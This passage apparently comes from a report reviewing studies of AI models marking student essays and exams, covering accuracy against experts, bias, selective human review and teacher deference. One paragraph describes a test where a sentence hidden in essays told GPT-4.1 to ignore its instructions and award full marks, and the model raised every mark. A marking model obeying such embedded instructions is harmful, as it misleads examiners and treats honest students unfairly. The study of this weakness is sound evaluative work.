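Part of this pattern would appear with any second marker. An expert who gives an essay 75 has sometimes been a little generous, so a second opinion will tend to be lower. OpRaise compared the models with a single formal mark for each essay, so its results don't show how much of the pattern is due to this. Its measure of spread is better evidence of a fault in the models. A score of 1 means a model's marks are as spread out as the experts', and two examiners with the same standards would normally be close to that. The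 models scored between 0.47 (Gemini on the Cambridge essays) and 0.82 (Claude on the Nottingham essays).

The team tried to correct the bias by giving the models the usual spread of marks and explicitly instructing them to counter it. Neither the best instructions nor combining the three models removed the bias.

The pull towards the middle does most harm at the top and bottom boundaries. An essay that deserves 72 but loses three marks is no longer a first, and an essay that deserves 38 but gains three becomes a pass. At 60, the boundary between an upper and a lower second, the average pull is close to zero, though errors in both directions still change results. A university could stretch the models' marks to match the usual spread, but the essays would stay in the same order. At Manchester Metropolitan, where the rank correlation was 0.36, stretching the marks would have moved many of the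 wrong students up.

*AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a study of 50 bioscience essays in which two versions of ChatGPT gave higher marks than humans on average. Both versions were too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. The study used seven marking criteria and four prompts. The article does not name the versions, so it is unclear how far the result applies to current models.

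### Length, vocabulary and instructions hidden in the essay

A model can also give marks for qualities that the experts ignored. OpRaise measured each essay's length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and connections between ideas. All four predicted the models' marks, mostly weakly, but had almost no relationship with the experts' marks. Vocabulary had the strongest effect on the combined mark, and influenced Gemini and Claude more than GPT.

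The models gave longer essays higher marks but the experts did not, so the models seem to reward length and style for their own sake. These effects are small but might grow if students started padding their essays.

The Estonian study of school-leaving essays suggests that a model may also mark text like its own too generously. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays using the marking criteria, then mark them in a separate step. It gave 19 of them full marks. With the same marking instructions, it gave the students' essays an average of 18 out of 27, while human markers gave them an average of 14. Students under exam pressure might well write worse essays than a model with access to the criteria. But without human marks for the generated essays, it is unclear how much of the gap between GPT-4.1's marks for the two sets of essays reflects quality.

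In another test, the researchers added a sentence to each of 100 essays by younger students, telling the model to ignore its instructions and award full marks. GPT-4.1 raised every essay's mark, by an average of 6.4 out of 27 and by as much as 16. The researchers had not protected the model against such instructions, and they note that defences are being developed. An expert who read the essay would probably notice the sentence, but a reviewer who saw only the mark and the model's reasons might not. Comparing model and expert marks on ordinary essays would not reveal this weakness.

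### Why one exam gives a different answer from another

Models can come much closer to experts on short answers. *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading* (Sidali, Soret and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 902 answers to 12 exam questions on liver and digestive diseases at Sorbonne University in Paris. The models were from 2025, and all have since had successors. Three doctors gave each answer 0, half a mark or 1, and the majority mark became the reference. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the reference mark with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 between pairs of doctors.

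Sidali and colleagues call this near-human performance, but their comparison favours the model. They compared Claude with the majority of three doctors, which is a steadier target than one doctor. Each doctor's kappa with the majority was 0.95 to 0.97, but this is inflated because each doctor helped form the majority. A fair figure for a doctor probably lies between that range and the doctors' agreement with one another. Claude did well at this task, but the gap between it and the doctors was likely wider than it first appears.

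Marking a short factual answer mostly means comparing it with a list of acceptable ones, while an essay leaves more to judgement. More demanding essays also seem to be harder for models to mark. Karjus and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Estonian essays from the ninth and twelfth years of school. The older students wrote about 400 words instead of 200, used more sources and had to sustain a longer argument. On the 27-mark scale, GPT-4.1's average error rose from 2.9 marks on the younger students' essays to 5.0 on the older students', and Gemini's from 3.0 to 3.4. Length alone may not be the cause. In the Paris study, the number of words needed for a full answer had no clear relationship with agreement, though 12 questions are too few to rule one out.

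An exam body can't choose a model for its own exam from a general ranking. GPT-4o did worst of the six models in Paris, with a kappa of about 0.3, but in Estonia an earlier version of it had the smallest average error of five models on the younger students' essays. Newer models were not always better. In Paris, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.77 to 0.79, below that of an older OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4o3.

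A language model may not be the best tool for some parts of the mark scheme. Karjus and colleagues also trained conventional software on features of the marked Estonian essays, such as vocabulary and the number of punctuation errors. On the language criteria, this software did about as well as the language models or better, and its advantage was clearest in spelling, punctuation and layout. The comparison slightly favours the software because it could give fractions of a mark and the language models could not.

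Small changes to a prompt can change how strictly a model marks partly correct work. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on marking 28 students' maths exams. The developers of these three models have since released newer ones. One prompt required complete justification, and a more lenient one gave credit for partly correct reasoning. The lenient prompt reduced every model's average error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error in the total mark fell from 12.7 to 8.0, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so its marks were closer to the human marks on average but a worse guide to which students had done better.

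The sample is small, and the researchers wrote the lenient prompt after early results showed the strict one was too harsh, so the improvement might be smaller on a new exam. In Estonia, a harsher prompt made little difference. GPT-4.1 gave the older students an average of 4.7 marks too many with the original prompt and 4.3 with the harsher one.

The Estonian paper concludes that the models always stayed within the range of the human marks, but its own results contradict this. Depending on the model, between 46 and 68 per cent of total marks were within the range for the younger students, and between 36 and 55 per cent for the older ones. The range was also generous. Karjus and colleagues set the bottom of it by adding up the lower of the two human marks on each of the nine criteria, and the top by adding up the higher marks. If two markers each gave an essay 14 in total but differed by one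 mark on eight criteria, four in each direction, the range would run from 10 to 18. A model's total of 10 or 18 would then count as within the human range, although both markers had given 14.

Averages over many studies can hide even more disagreement between machine and human marks. *Differences between human and AI scoring* (Li, Xiao and Mao, 2026) combined 21 studies of English-language writing and speaking tests. It used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the average machine mark and the average human mark by the typical spread of marks. Overall, d was −0.14, with the machines marking slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant. This does not show that machines and people give the same marks, because d compares only averages. If a model gave half the students ten marks too many and the other half ten too few, d would be zero.

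The studies also differed so much that their average describes few of them. Conventional scoring software gave marks close to human marks on average. Five studies of general language models gave a d of −1.14, meaning the models' marks were more than one standard deviation lower than people's. That figure is uncertain because the same data may have been counted twice: two of the five studies appear in the paper with identical averages, spreads and numbers of students. The evidence is also narrower than the 401,698 participants in the title suggest, because about 88 per cent of them come from one 2014 study of conventional software. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so none of the studies tested the models now in use.

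Li and colleagues found that language models gave lower marks than people did, while ChatGPT gave higher marks than the bioscience markers. In Estonia, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the younger students 3.7 marks too few, and GPT-4.1 gave the older ones 4.7 marks too many. Because the errors run in both directions, an exam body could not apply one standard correction to every model.

### When the experts disagree

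The expert marks used as a reference are also uncertain. Two people marked each of the 764 essays by older students in the Estonian trial. One set of marks included seven perfect scores and the other included two, but no essay received a perfect score from both markers. The third markings and successful appeals in the real exam also suggest that markers disagree. One person's marks can vary too. When a doctor in the Paris study marked the same answers again at least three months later, the kappa between the doctor's two sets of marks was 0.85, lower than the doctor's agreement with either colleague.

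Errors in examiners' own marks limit how closely any model can match an expert. Suppose two equally good examiners make independent errors, and their marks correlate at 0.6. A model that always gave the ideal mark would then correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with either examiner. A model that correlated at 0.65 with one examiner would match that examiner more closely than the other examiner did.

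A model's marks might match examiners' marks closely because the model is steadier than any one person, or because it shares a bias with the examiners, such as a preference for fluent writing. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with an agreement study unless they also check what the marks depend on.

OpRaise describes the kappa of 0.61 at Cambridge as close to what one would expect between two human markers. That expectation comes from essay marking in general, since the study compared the models with only one formal mark for each essay. Even if it is right, a model and an examiner could reach the same kappa as two examiners but with different kinds of error. When the three models re-marked 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave the same mark 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and GPT 84 per cent. The models also agreed with one another much more than their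 combined marks agreed with the experts, with a kappa above 0.74 for every pair. Models that agree on a mark may be making the same mistake, so a university should not treat a second model as an independent second marker.

Exam bodies can improve the reference mark by having several experts mark each script independently, then taking the average or majority mark. They can also learn from the disagreements. Of the five Paris questions on which the doctors agreed least, four were also among those on which the two best models did worst. Sidali and colleagues suspect that these questions, or their marking guidance, were not precise enough. If so, a clearer mark scheme might help both people and models. If a question cannot be made more precise, wide disagreement among experts is a reason not to let a model mark it alone.

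### What staff and students would accept

OpRaise also held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students. Participants tolerated differences between human markers, and some welcomed them as part of academic judgement, but they were less willing to accept variation from software. A student in Manchester worried that someone who got a bad result from AI might feel their work "hasn't been received by anyone of importance". Some students said they would feel cheated. *AI in University Assessment*, a summary from ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that funded the project, attributes this view to "many students", although only 11 took part.

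Participants did not object mainly to the quality of the comments. Human markers had written 100 to 200 words on each essay, and the models wrote three to eight times as much. When the team kept the comments to the same length, participants found it hard to tell which ones a person had written. Once they knew, they disagreed about which were better. Some suggested that people would have more confidence in a "specialised marking tool" than in "AI marking", though renaming it would not make the marks more accurate.

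Trust between staff, students and universities was already low, and some staff suspected that universities wanted to use AI to cut jobs. Participants and the project's advisory board still saw some uses for it, such as checking for inconsistent marking. The board wanted another person to look at an essay if the model's mark differed widely from the examiner's, and wanted people to keep the final decision. The groups were too small to show how common these opinions are, but their views suggest that closer agreement between model and expert marks would not remove every objection.

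### Differences between groups of students

A model can match expert marks closely on average and still give one group of students lower marks than it should. Johnson and Zhang (2024) found group differences in GPT-4o's marks on about 13,000 essays. Newer models may show larger differences, smaller ones or none.

A newer experiment changed only what the model was told about the writer. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes how Stanford researchers Tan and Phalen asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders. They first gave the models no information about the writers. They then added random descriptions, such as the writer's race, gender, disability or level of achievement, and later replaced these with names associated with a gender or race. In one case, a model told that the writer was high-achieving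 advised the student to address counterarguments. When told that the same essay was by a struggling writer, it corrected the spelling and rewrote an unclear sentence.

This design gives better evidence of cause than comparing different students' essays, because the writing stays the same. But the study tested comments, and a model that changes its comments may not change its marks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. All are now old, although Sparks notes that products used in schools are commonly built on them.

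An exam body can prevent this effect by removing names and descriptions before the model sees the essay. That would not help if the writing itself gives the model clues about the student, or if the model rewards a style that some groups use less. OpRaise found that models rewarded a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, so a student writing in a second language could lose marks for style despite a sound argument. OpRaise warns that some groups may be more affected than others but does not report marks by group. The Paris answers were anonymous, so that study could not compare groups either.

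The remaining evidence is weak. Heinrich and colleagues found slightly fewer requests to re-mark work graded by GPT-4 in nearly all the subgroups they examined, which included students whose parents had not been to university, but some groups may be less willing to complain. Li and colleagues advise keeping people involved in marking lower-level learners of English, but their analysis found that language level had no significant effect on the difference between machine and human marks.

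Researchers also have to account for the tendency of models to pull marks towards the middle. If one group has low marks on average and another has high marks, a model that does this will raise the first group's marks and lower the second's, even if nothing in the essays reveals who wrote them. Comparing students who received the same mark from the experts helps to separate this effect from bias against a group, but it assumes that the experts were fair. If they marked one group too harshly, a model that copied them exactly would appear unbiased.

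## Reviewing every output or only the doubtful ones

Agreement studies show how often a model's marks differ from an expert's, but not which marks will be wrong in the next exam. An exam body can have people check every mark or only those that show signs of doubt. Researchers have tried both on real student work and disagree about whether the signs of doubt are good enough for choosing which marks to check.

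### Checking every mark in two mathematics courses

*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes the marking of six ten-minute tests that students took in class in two undergraduate mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Each test had two handwritten exercises. The stakes were low, because all six tests together could add at most one point to a final exam mark out of 20. Software cut each answer out of the scanned page, without the student's name. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, then scored the answer five times using a worked solution and a detailed marking key. The highest score became the provisional mark, because the researchers considered an undeserved low mark more harmful than an undeserved high one. Finally, a person looked at the answer, the five scores and the model's reasons,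 and accepted or changed the mark.

To measure the time saved, the researchers had six experienced markers work both with and without the model's help, on different questions and in different orders. Marking with the model took 23 per cent less time on average. That estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval, 1 to 41 per cent), and the paper's introduction gives 16 per cent without explaining the difference. In two of the twelve comparisons, the marker was slower with the model. The timings also leave out the work of writing the marking keys, which the researchers had to revise repeatedly.

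Much of that revision was needed because GPT-5.1 followed the keys too literally. One early key offered four points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that did not help solve the problem. It also sometimes gave full marks when a line of working happened to resemble the final answer. In about 3 per cent of comparisons, the gap between a person's mark and the model's was larger than any gap between two people's marks.

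These are the errors that the markers noticed. The study can't show how many they missed, because they could see the model's score while choosing their own. When the score was visible, the typical gap between marks shrank but the average gap stayed about the same. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attribute this pattern to anchoring. The markers' close agreement with GPT-5.1 is therefore weak evidence that its marks were right.

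The researchers also flagged answers whose five scores varied widely, hoping to pick out the doubtful marks automatically. They found no threshold that reliably separated errors from harmless variation, and concluded that a person had to look at every mark.

### Re-marking only when repeated scores disagree

SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation) relies on the kind of signal that failed in Brussels. The preprint *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) tests it on the work of 46 graduate students in a programming course for psychologists. They answered 130 questions across five assignments, and each answer could earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

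Suppose a model scores one answer 20 times and gives it 0.75 in 13 runs and 0.5 in the other seven. The most common score, 0.75, becomes the provisional score. Its share of the runs, 13 out of 20 or 0.65, is the model's certainty. SURE sends every answer with a certainty below 0.7 to a person, whose score replaces the model's. If the model had given 0.75 in 14 runs, the certainty would have been 0.7 and the model's score would have stood without human review.

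The researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 using the first assignment. They tried many models and settings, and for each they found the threshold that best balanced errors caught against unnecessary flags. They then fixed the threshold at the median of these values and used it on the other four assignments.

The researchers simulated the human re-marking. Four people had already marked the answers, though one covered only two assignments. The researchers replaced each flagged score with one of these people's scores, picked at random. A score counted as correct if it matched the one most of the human markers had given.

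On the four later assignments, SURE with a single small model saved more than 80 per cent of the marking time in some cases, but only 78 to 89 per cent of the scores were correct, compared with 91 to 95 per cent for the human markers. Pooling the scores of three models raised accuracy up to 93 per cent. The pooled models disagreed more often, so people had to re-mark more answers, and the time saved fell to between 26 and 58 per cent.

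After the re-marking, the single models were still too harsh by an average of 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one human marker was about as harsh. The pooled models showed no clear bias. Without re-marking, the pooled models had put one student's assignment grade 3.2 points outside the range of the human grades on a ten-point scale. The largest gap with re-marking was 0.4 points.

These results probably overstate how well SURE would work in practice. The people who supplied the replacement scores had also helped decide which scores were correct, and with the pooled models they still did between 42 and 74 per cent of the marking. Much of the agreement with human marks therefore came from replacing the model's scores with human ones. These markers also hadn't seen the model's scores, so they could not be anchored by them, as a teacher reviewing flagged answers might be.

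The researchers later tried GPT-5, a larger model that OpenAI has since replaced. Its repeated scores rarely differed, so SURE flagged few of them and saved 93 per cent of the marking time. The preprint suggests that such models might remove the need for human oversight. But 13 per cent of the course grades fell outside the human range, by up to half a point. GPT-5 was also consistent whether or not it was right, so the low number of flags is weak evidence of its accuracy. When the researchers pooled GPT-5 with two weaker models, 96 per cent of course grades fell within the range, but the time saved dropped to about 40 per cent.

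### What the filters let through in a chemistry exam

In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) tested three signs of doubt other than variation between runs, using a final exam at ETH Zurich. Teaching assistants marked the exam as usual, and only their marks counted. OpenAI's o4-mini, since superseded, also marked 13,616 answers from 296 students who had agreed to take part. It received an image of each page with the matching page of the mark scheme.

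The simplest filter uses only the model's mark. On an earlier exam, models had been more likely to mark right answers wrong than to mark wrong answers right, so the researchers accepted high marks and sent low ones to a person. The table compares the accepted marks with the teaching assistants' marks.

| Marks accepted without review | Share of all answers | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
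| All | 100% | 24% | 14% |
| At least half the points | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| Full points only | 27% | 0% | 20% |

The last row has a zero because the strictest filter accepts only full points, which can't be too low. However, one in five of the marks it accepts is too generous. This affects about 735 answers, or two to three per student, and adds roughly 1.5 points to the average total on a 60-point exam. In one case the model gave full points for an equation in which the electric charges did not balance. Students are unlikely to appeal against marks that are too generous.

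Cvengros and Kortemeyer recommend accepting full-point marks even in high-stakes exams. This is reasonable if the exam body mainly wants to protect individual students from harsh marks. It is harder to defend when students compete for a fixed number of places, because one student's extra points can keep another from getting a place.

A second filter compares each mark with what the student would be expected to score. A statistical model estimates the student's ability (θ), the question's difficulty (b) and how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students (a). The expected share of the points is then

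p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The researchers accepted a mark if its share of the available points was within 0.5 of this expectation. If a student's expected share was 0.7, for example, the filter would accept any share from 0.2 to 1. With such a wide tolerance, it accepted 85 per cent of the marks, but only about 64 per cent of those matched the teaching assistant's mark exactly, the same proportion as without the filter. Students' total marks did move closer to the human totals.

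This filter could also be unfair. If a weak student writes an excellent answer and the model wrongly gives it a low mark, the mark matches expectations and nobody checks it. The filter would flag the same mark for review if it went to a strong student.

The third filter sends every question that involves drawing or graphs to a person. The model matched the teaching assistants on only a third of the answers to the graphing question, compared with about three-quarters of short written answers. In one diagram, it mistook an arrow marking the energy axis for an electron and gave no points for a correct answer. This filter is easy to explain to students and does not depend on the model's confidence. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) reports that combining the first two filters substantially improved agreement but required more human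 marking.

The model in Zurich cost only about $100 to run, but teaching assistants would still have to mark the half of the 296 scripts that it could not be trusted with. That would bring the total to about $1,225, compared with about $2,250 for having assistants mark every script. Scanning the scripts took another $1,400 of senior staff time, which would cancel the saving in a department that did not already scan its exams.

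### Why confident errors escape

Scoring an answer repeatedly shows how much the model's output varies. If an error comes from randomness in generation, some runs will probably avoid it and the scores will differ. But if the model misreads a symbol, misapplies the mark scheme or favours long answers, it may make the same error every time, giving scores as consistent as those for an easy answer.

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models decide whether science answers met a marking criterion, five times for each answer. All five decisions agreed in 89.5 per cent of cases, yet roughly a quarter of the final decisions were wrong, so at least about 15 per cent of all the decisions were both unanimous and wrong. The researchers also measured how well agreement between runs separated right decisions from wrong ones, and the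 average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

Asking the models how confident they were worked a little better, at 0.57 to 0.64. But the models usually stated high confidence, so a threshold that sounds cautious, such as 80 per cent, might flag few decisions. The researchers also calculated how many decisions a school could accept without review while keeping errors among them to 10 per cent. Using the larger models' stated confidence, the school could accept 31 per cent of decisions on one set of short science answers but only 4 per cent on long chemistry answers.

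These findings are less encouraging than SURE's. SURE used 20 runs instead of five and a scale with five possible scores, which makes doubt easier to detect. It also worked best when it pooled different models. Pooling can catch one model's consistent errors, but only if the other models don't share them. In OpRaise, three leading models marking psychology essays agreed with one another much more than with the experts.

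A better signal may have to come from outside the model. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) grouped similar student answers and checked whether people had marked the answers in each group alike. Mixed marks suggested that answers of that kind were hard to judge. The researchers combined this with the model's own signs of confidence. The small model they used judged 70 per cent of all answers correctly. After they set aside the 40 per cent with the lowest confidence, it was right on about 90 per cent of the rest. The method requires people to mark some answers first, a tenth of them in this study. The model would still misjudge about 6 per cent of all answers without a person reading them.

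*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy and retrains it on teachers' corrections. On three sets of short answers, it marked 35 to 65 per cent of answers automatically with a kappa of at least 0.80. Some students can still get the wrong result at that level of agreement.

### Settling the mark scheme before marking starts

Some confident errors come from the mark scheme. In the programming course, one scheme told markers to deduct a point if the student "doesn't explicitly mention division by zero". GPT-4o deducted the point even from students who had written that you cannot divide by 0, and 45 per cent of the scores on that question were wrong. Running the model again would probably not have exposed the problem, because the model was following the instruction. The researchers changed the scheme to ask whether students had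 "somehow" explained the point, and the error rate fell to 14 per cent. They had also switched to other models, so the new wording may not account for the whole improvement.

*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeHITL, a system that lets experts fix such problems in advance. GPT-4o first marks a set of answers that experts have already marked. It then generates questions about the mark scheme, such as what a term means or how fully an answer must explain an idea. An expert answers the questions linked to the marks the model was least confident about, and a language model answers the rest. The system keeps the replies that lead to correct marks and uses them to add explanatory rules to the scheme, without changing the experts' original wording.

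The researchers tested GradeHITL on 1,376 teachers' answers to six questions about teaching mathematics. With the original scheme and no added rules, GPT-4o graded an average of 62 per cent of the test answers correctly. An existing system that revises the scheme without human help raised this to about 80 per cent, and GradeHITL reached 82 per cent. GradeHITL gained two to four percentage points over the automatic system on each question, but each question had only about 46 test answers, so a two-point gain is about one more answer graded correctly.

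The experiment therefore gives only weak support for asking an expert, especially since a language model answered many of the questions. It gives better support for revising the scheme in some way before marking. GradeHITL also needs a large batch of marked answers to every question, which exam bodies that write new questions each session do not have. It marked 28 per cent of answers to the hardest question wrongly, so people would still have to review its marks.

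### Uncertainty, boundaries and chance

Review by uncertainty and review near a grade boundary can select quite different scripts. A model might give one essay 49 in all 20 runs, one mark below the pass mark of 50, and give another between 72 and 78, always a first-class mark. Review by uncertainty would select only the second essay, though a small error matters far more for the essay marked 49. Exam bodies can use both checks, as Texas does in its state tests.

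How well boundary review works depends on how many marks either side of the boundary people check. When Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran their model on the whole chemistry exam five times, a student's total typically differed by about two points out of 60 between any two runs, and by more than five points in about one comparison in 20. If people checked only totals within one point of the pass mark, some students further away would pass or fail depending on which run was used.

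Neither method shows how many errors remain in the marks nobody checked, because reading only flagged answers shows only how often flagged answers are wrong. To estimate the error rate among the rest, an exam body has to check a random sample of them. If reviewers read 300 unflagged answers and find 13 wrong marks, the true rate is probably between about 2.5 and 7 per cent. If they find none, it could still be as high as 1 per cent. Reviewers should mark the sample without seeing the model's marks, since those marks would influence them to miss some errors and make the estimate too low.

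### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A person should review an output when

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, L is the harm an uncorrected error would do, and c is the cost of the review. Review by uncertainty selects outputs with a high p, and boundary review selects those with a high L. Estimates of r have to come from experiments in which teachers check marks that the researchers know are wrong.

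In this invented example, a model marks 10,000 answers and gets 8 per cent of them wrong, which is 800 errors. A filter flags a quarter of the answers, and these include 60 per cent of the errors, or 480. Reviewers correct 80 per cent of the errors they see, or 384. They miss the other 96, and they never see the 320 errors that the filter didn't flag.

| Answers reviewed | Number read | Errors corrected | Errors left |
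|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| A random quarter | 2,500 | 160 | 640 |
| The flagged quarter | 2,500 | 384 | 416 |
| All | 10,000 | 640 | 160 |

Reviewers who read the quarter of answers selected by the filter correct more than twice as many errors as reviewers who read a random quarter. But more than half of the original errors remain, mostly in answers that nobody read.

The rule can show whether people should read the other 7,500 answers too. About 19 per cent of the flagged marks are wrong, compared with 4.3 per cent of the unflagged ones. If each review costs £2, reviewing a flagged answer is worthwhile when leaving an error would do more than about £13 of harm, and reviewing an unflagged one when it would do more than about £59. For a practice test, the harm might be below both figures. If one wrong mark could make a student lose a university place, the harm would be far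 above both and, under the rule, it would be worth reading every answer except those with a tiny p.

Regulation may rule out reviewing only the doubtful outputs. If an exam consists of one essay, AI would be the sole marker of any script not flagged for human review, which Ofqual prohibits whatever the error rate.

The rule leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. In the same example, suppose they also wrongly change 2 per cent of the correct marks they look at. Reviewing the flagged quarter then adds about 40 errors and leaves 456 in total, while reviewing everything adds 184 and leaves 344. Reading the extra 7,500 answers would therefore remove a net 112 errors. If the reviewers wrongly changed 4 per cent of correct marks, reading the unflagged answers would add more errors than it removed.

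The rule also treats each error separately, but a single fault in a model can affect thousands of scripts. Finding one error may therefore be worth much more than correcting one mark, because it can lead someone to stop the marking.

The rule also doesn't account for which students bear the errors. Suppose half of the 320 unseen errors fall on a group that wrote a tenth of the unflagged answers. About 21 per cent of that group's unflagged marks would then be wrong, compared with 2.4 per cent for everyone else, though the total would be the same. This could happen if a model gave wrong marks with high confidence to a particular style of writing. The SURE researchers saw no obvious pattern in which students their procedure flagged, but they did not test for one. To detect unequal error rates, an exam body would have to check a large enough random sample of each group's unflagged answers.

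## Experiments on whether teachers correct wrong outputs

Whether a review is worthwhile depends partly on how often the reviewer corrects wrong outputs. In two experiments published in 2026, researchers gave teachers a misleading output and recorded what they did with it. The output was a wrong mark in one experiment and a made-up report on whether a machine had written the work in the other.

### One wrong mark, two labels

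In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers across Greece to re-mark one exercise each, in a subject they taught. The exercise had five parts, and the teachers could see which were right and which were wrong. They also saw a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always incorrect. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and the other half read that an algorithm had.

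For about half of each group, four of the five parts were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. A computer assigned both the label and the direction of the error at random. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured the gap between that mark and the fair one:

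gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Label | Average gap left | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | Algorithm | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | Algorithm | 1.81 | 40% |

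When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. On average, the remaining gap was 0.20 marks larger under the algorithm label, or about 14 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 22 per cent comes from a regression that compares teachers in the same county and field and adjusts for age, education, experience and other characteristics. The paper gives this effect as 0.300 marks in its table and 0.302 in its text. The estimate is 0.264 marks when the regression controls only for county and field.

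Because the computer assigned the labels at random, the simple and adjusted differences are both reasonable estimates. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted effect runs from 0.10 to 0.50 marks and includes the simple difference. The label probably mattered for harsh marks, but its effect was modest and the 22 per cent figure is imprecise.

The label made no clear difference for lenient marks. The estimate was −0.11 marks, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed them together.

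The researchers registered a plan before the experiment began. Its public version, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. It does not mention separate tests for harsh and lenient errors, but part of the registration is private, so the researchers may have planned these tests from the start. If they added them later, the result for harsh marks deserves more caution, because splitting a sample makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

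The paper concludes that teachers leave a harsh mark unchanged more often when it comes from an AI than from a colleague, but an average gap doesn't show how many teachers did so. If every teacher either kept the 5 or raised it to 8, about 46 per cent kept the colleague's mark and 53 per cent kept the algorithm's. If every teacher raised the mark only part of the way, nobody kept it. An exam body would want to know which happened, because training might help reviewers who never challenge a mark but not those who challenge it and correct it only partly.

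### Deference to AI and the pull of any number

Deference to AI means giving a mark more weight because an algorithm produced it, whereas anchoring can happen with a number from any source. To separate the two effects, researchers need one group that sees an AI mark, one that sees the same mark from a colleague, and one that sees no mark. The Greek experiment had only the first two groups.

The difference between those two groups is the evidence of deference to AI. For harsh marks, it was 0.2 to 0.3 marks out of 10. But teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up an average of 1.38 marks from the fair one, more than four times the larger estimate of the label's effect. For lenient marks, most of the error remained under both labels.

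Anchoring could explain much of the remaining error, but without a group that saw no suggested mark, it is unclear how much. Teachers may also have been reluctant to overrule a colleague. Some may not have accepted 2 as the right mark for one correct part out of five. In their comments, several teachers said they take a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account, and a teacher who marks this way might give a weak answer more than 2 even without seeing a suggested mark. Some may also have hurried, as the survey took about seven minutes and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. These other explanations should apply about equally under both labels, so they affect the size of the remaining error more than the comparison between labels.

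If anchoring does explain most of the remaining error, not telling reviewers that a mark came from AI would remove only the smaller problem. Having them choose their own mark before seeing the AI's would address both.

People also don't always defer to algorithms. Earlier experiments found algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. The Greek teachers were sceptical of AI marking in general, and their willingness to let AI mark student work averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. They still left more of the harsh error in place when the mark was labelled as an algorithm's.

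### Why some teachers might defer

After choosing a mark, the teachers rated whoever had suggested the 5 on intent, ability, responsibility, fairness, and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect each rating could explain. For harsh marks, they attribute 73 per cent of the effect to perceived ability and 47 per cent to perceived responsibility. The percentages total more than 100 because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed each one separately. They suggest that teachers see a strict algorithm as competent and accountable, and so are less willing to change its mark.

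The paper's own results make this explanation doubtful. Teachers rated the colleague's ability higher than the algorithm's for both harsh and lenient marks, although the difference was smaller for harsh ones. It is hard to see how the algorithm's perceived ability made teachers trust it more if they thought it was less able. The order of the questions is another problem, because teachers who had just left the 5 unchanged had a reason to rate its source as able. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

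When the marks were lenient, teachers rated the algorithm about two points lower than the colleague on several of these qualities. Goulas and colleagues link the lower ratings to stricter correction. But teachers removed only 40 per cent of the algorithm's lenient error on average, so despite their distrust, their final marks were still too high on average.

The label's effect on harsh marks was larger among some teachers. It was 0.46 marks among those under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's or doctoral degree, 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly, and 0.53 among humanities teachers. Among older teachers, science and mathematics teachers, and those with less education or technological confidence, it was small and not statistically significant. The teachers most confident with technology might therefore not be the best reviewers. But the confidence intervals for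 some groups overlap, and the researchers compared many groups, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

### What the Greek teachers did not have to do

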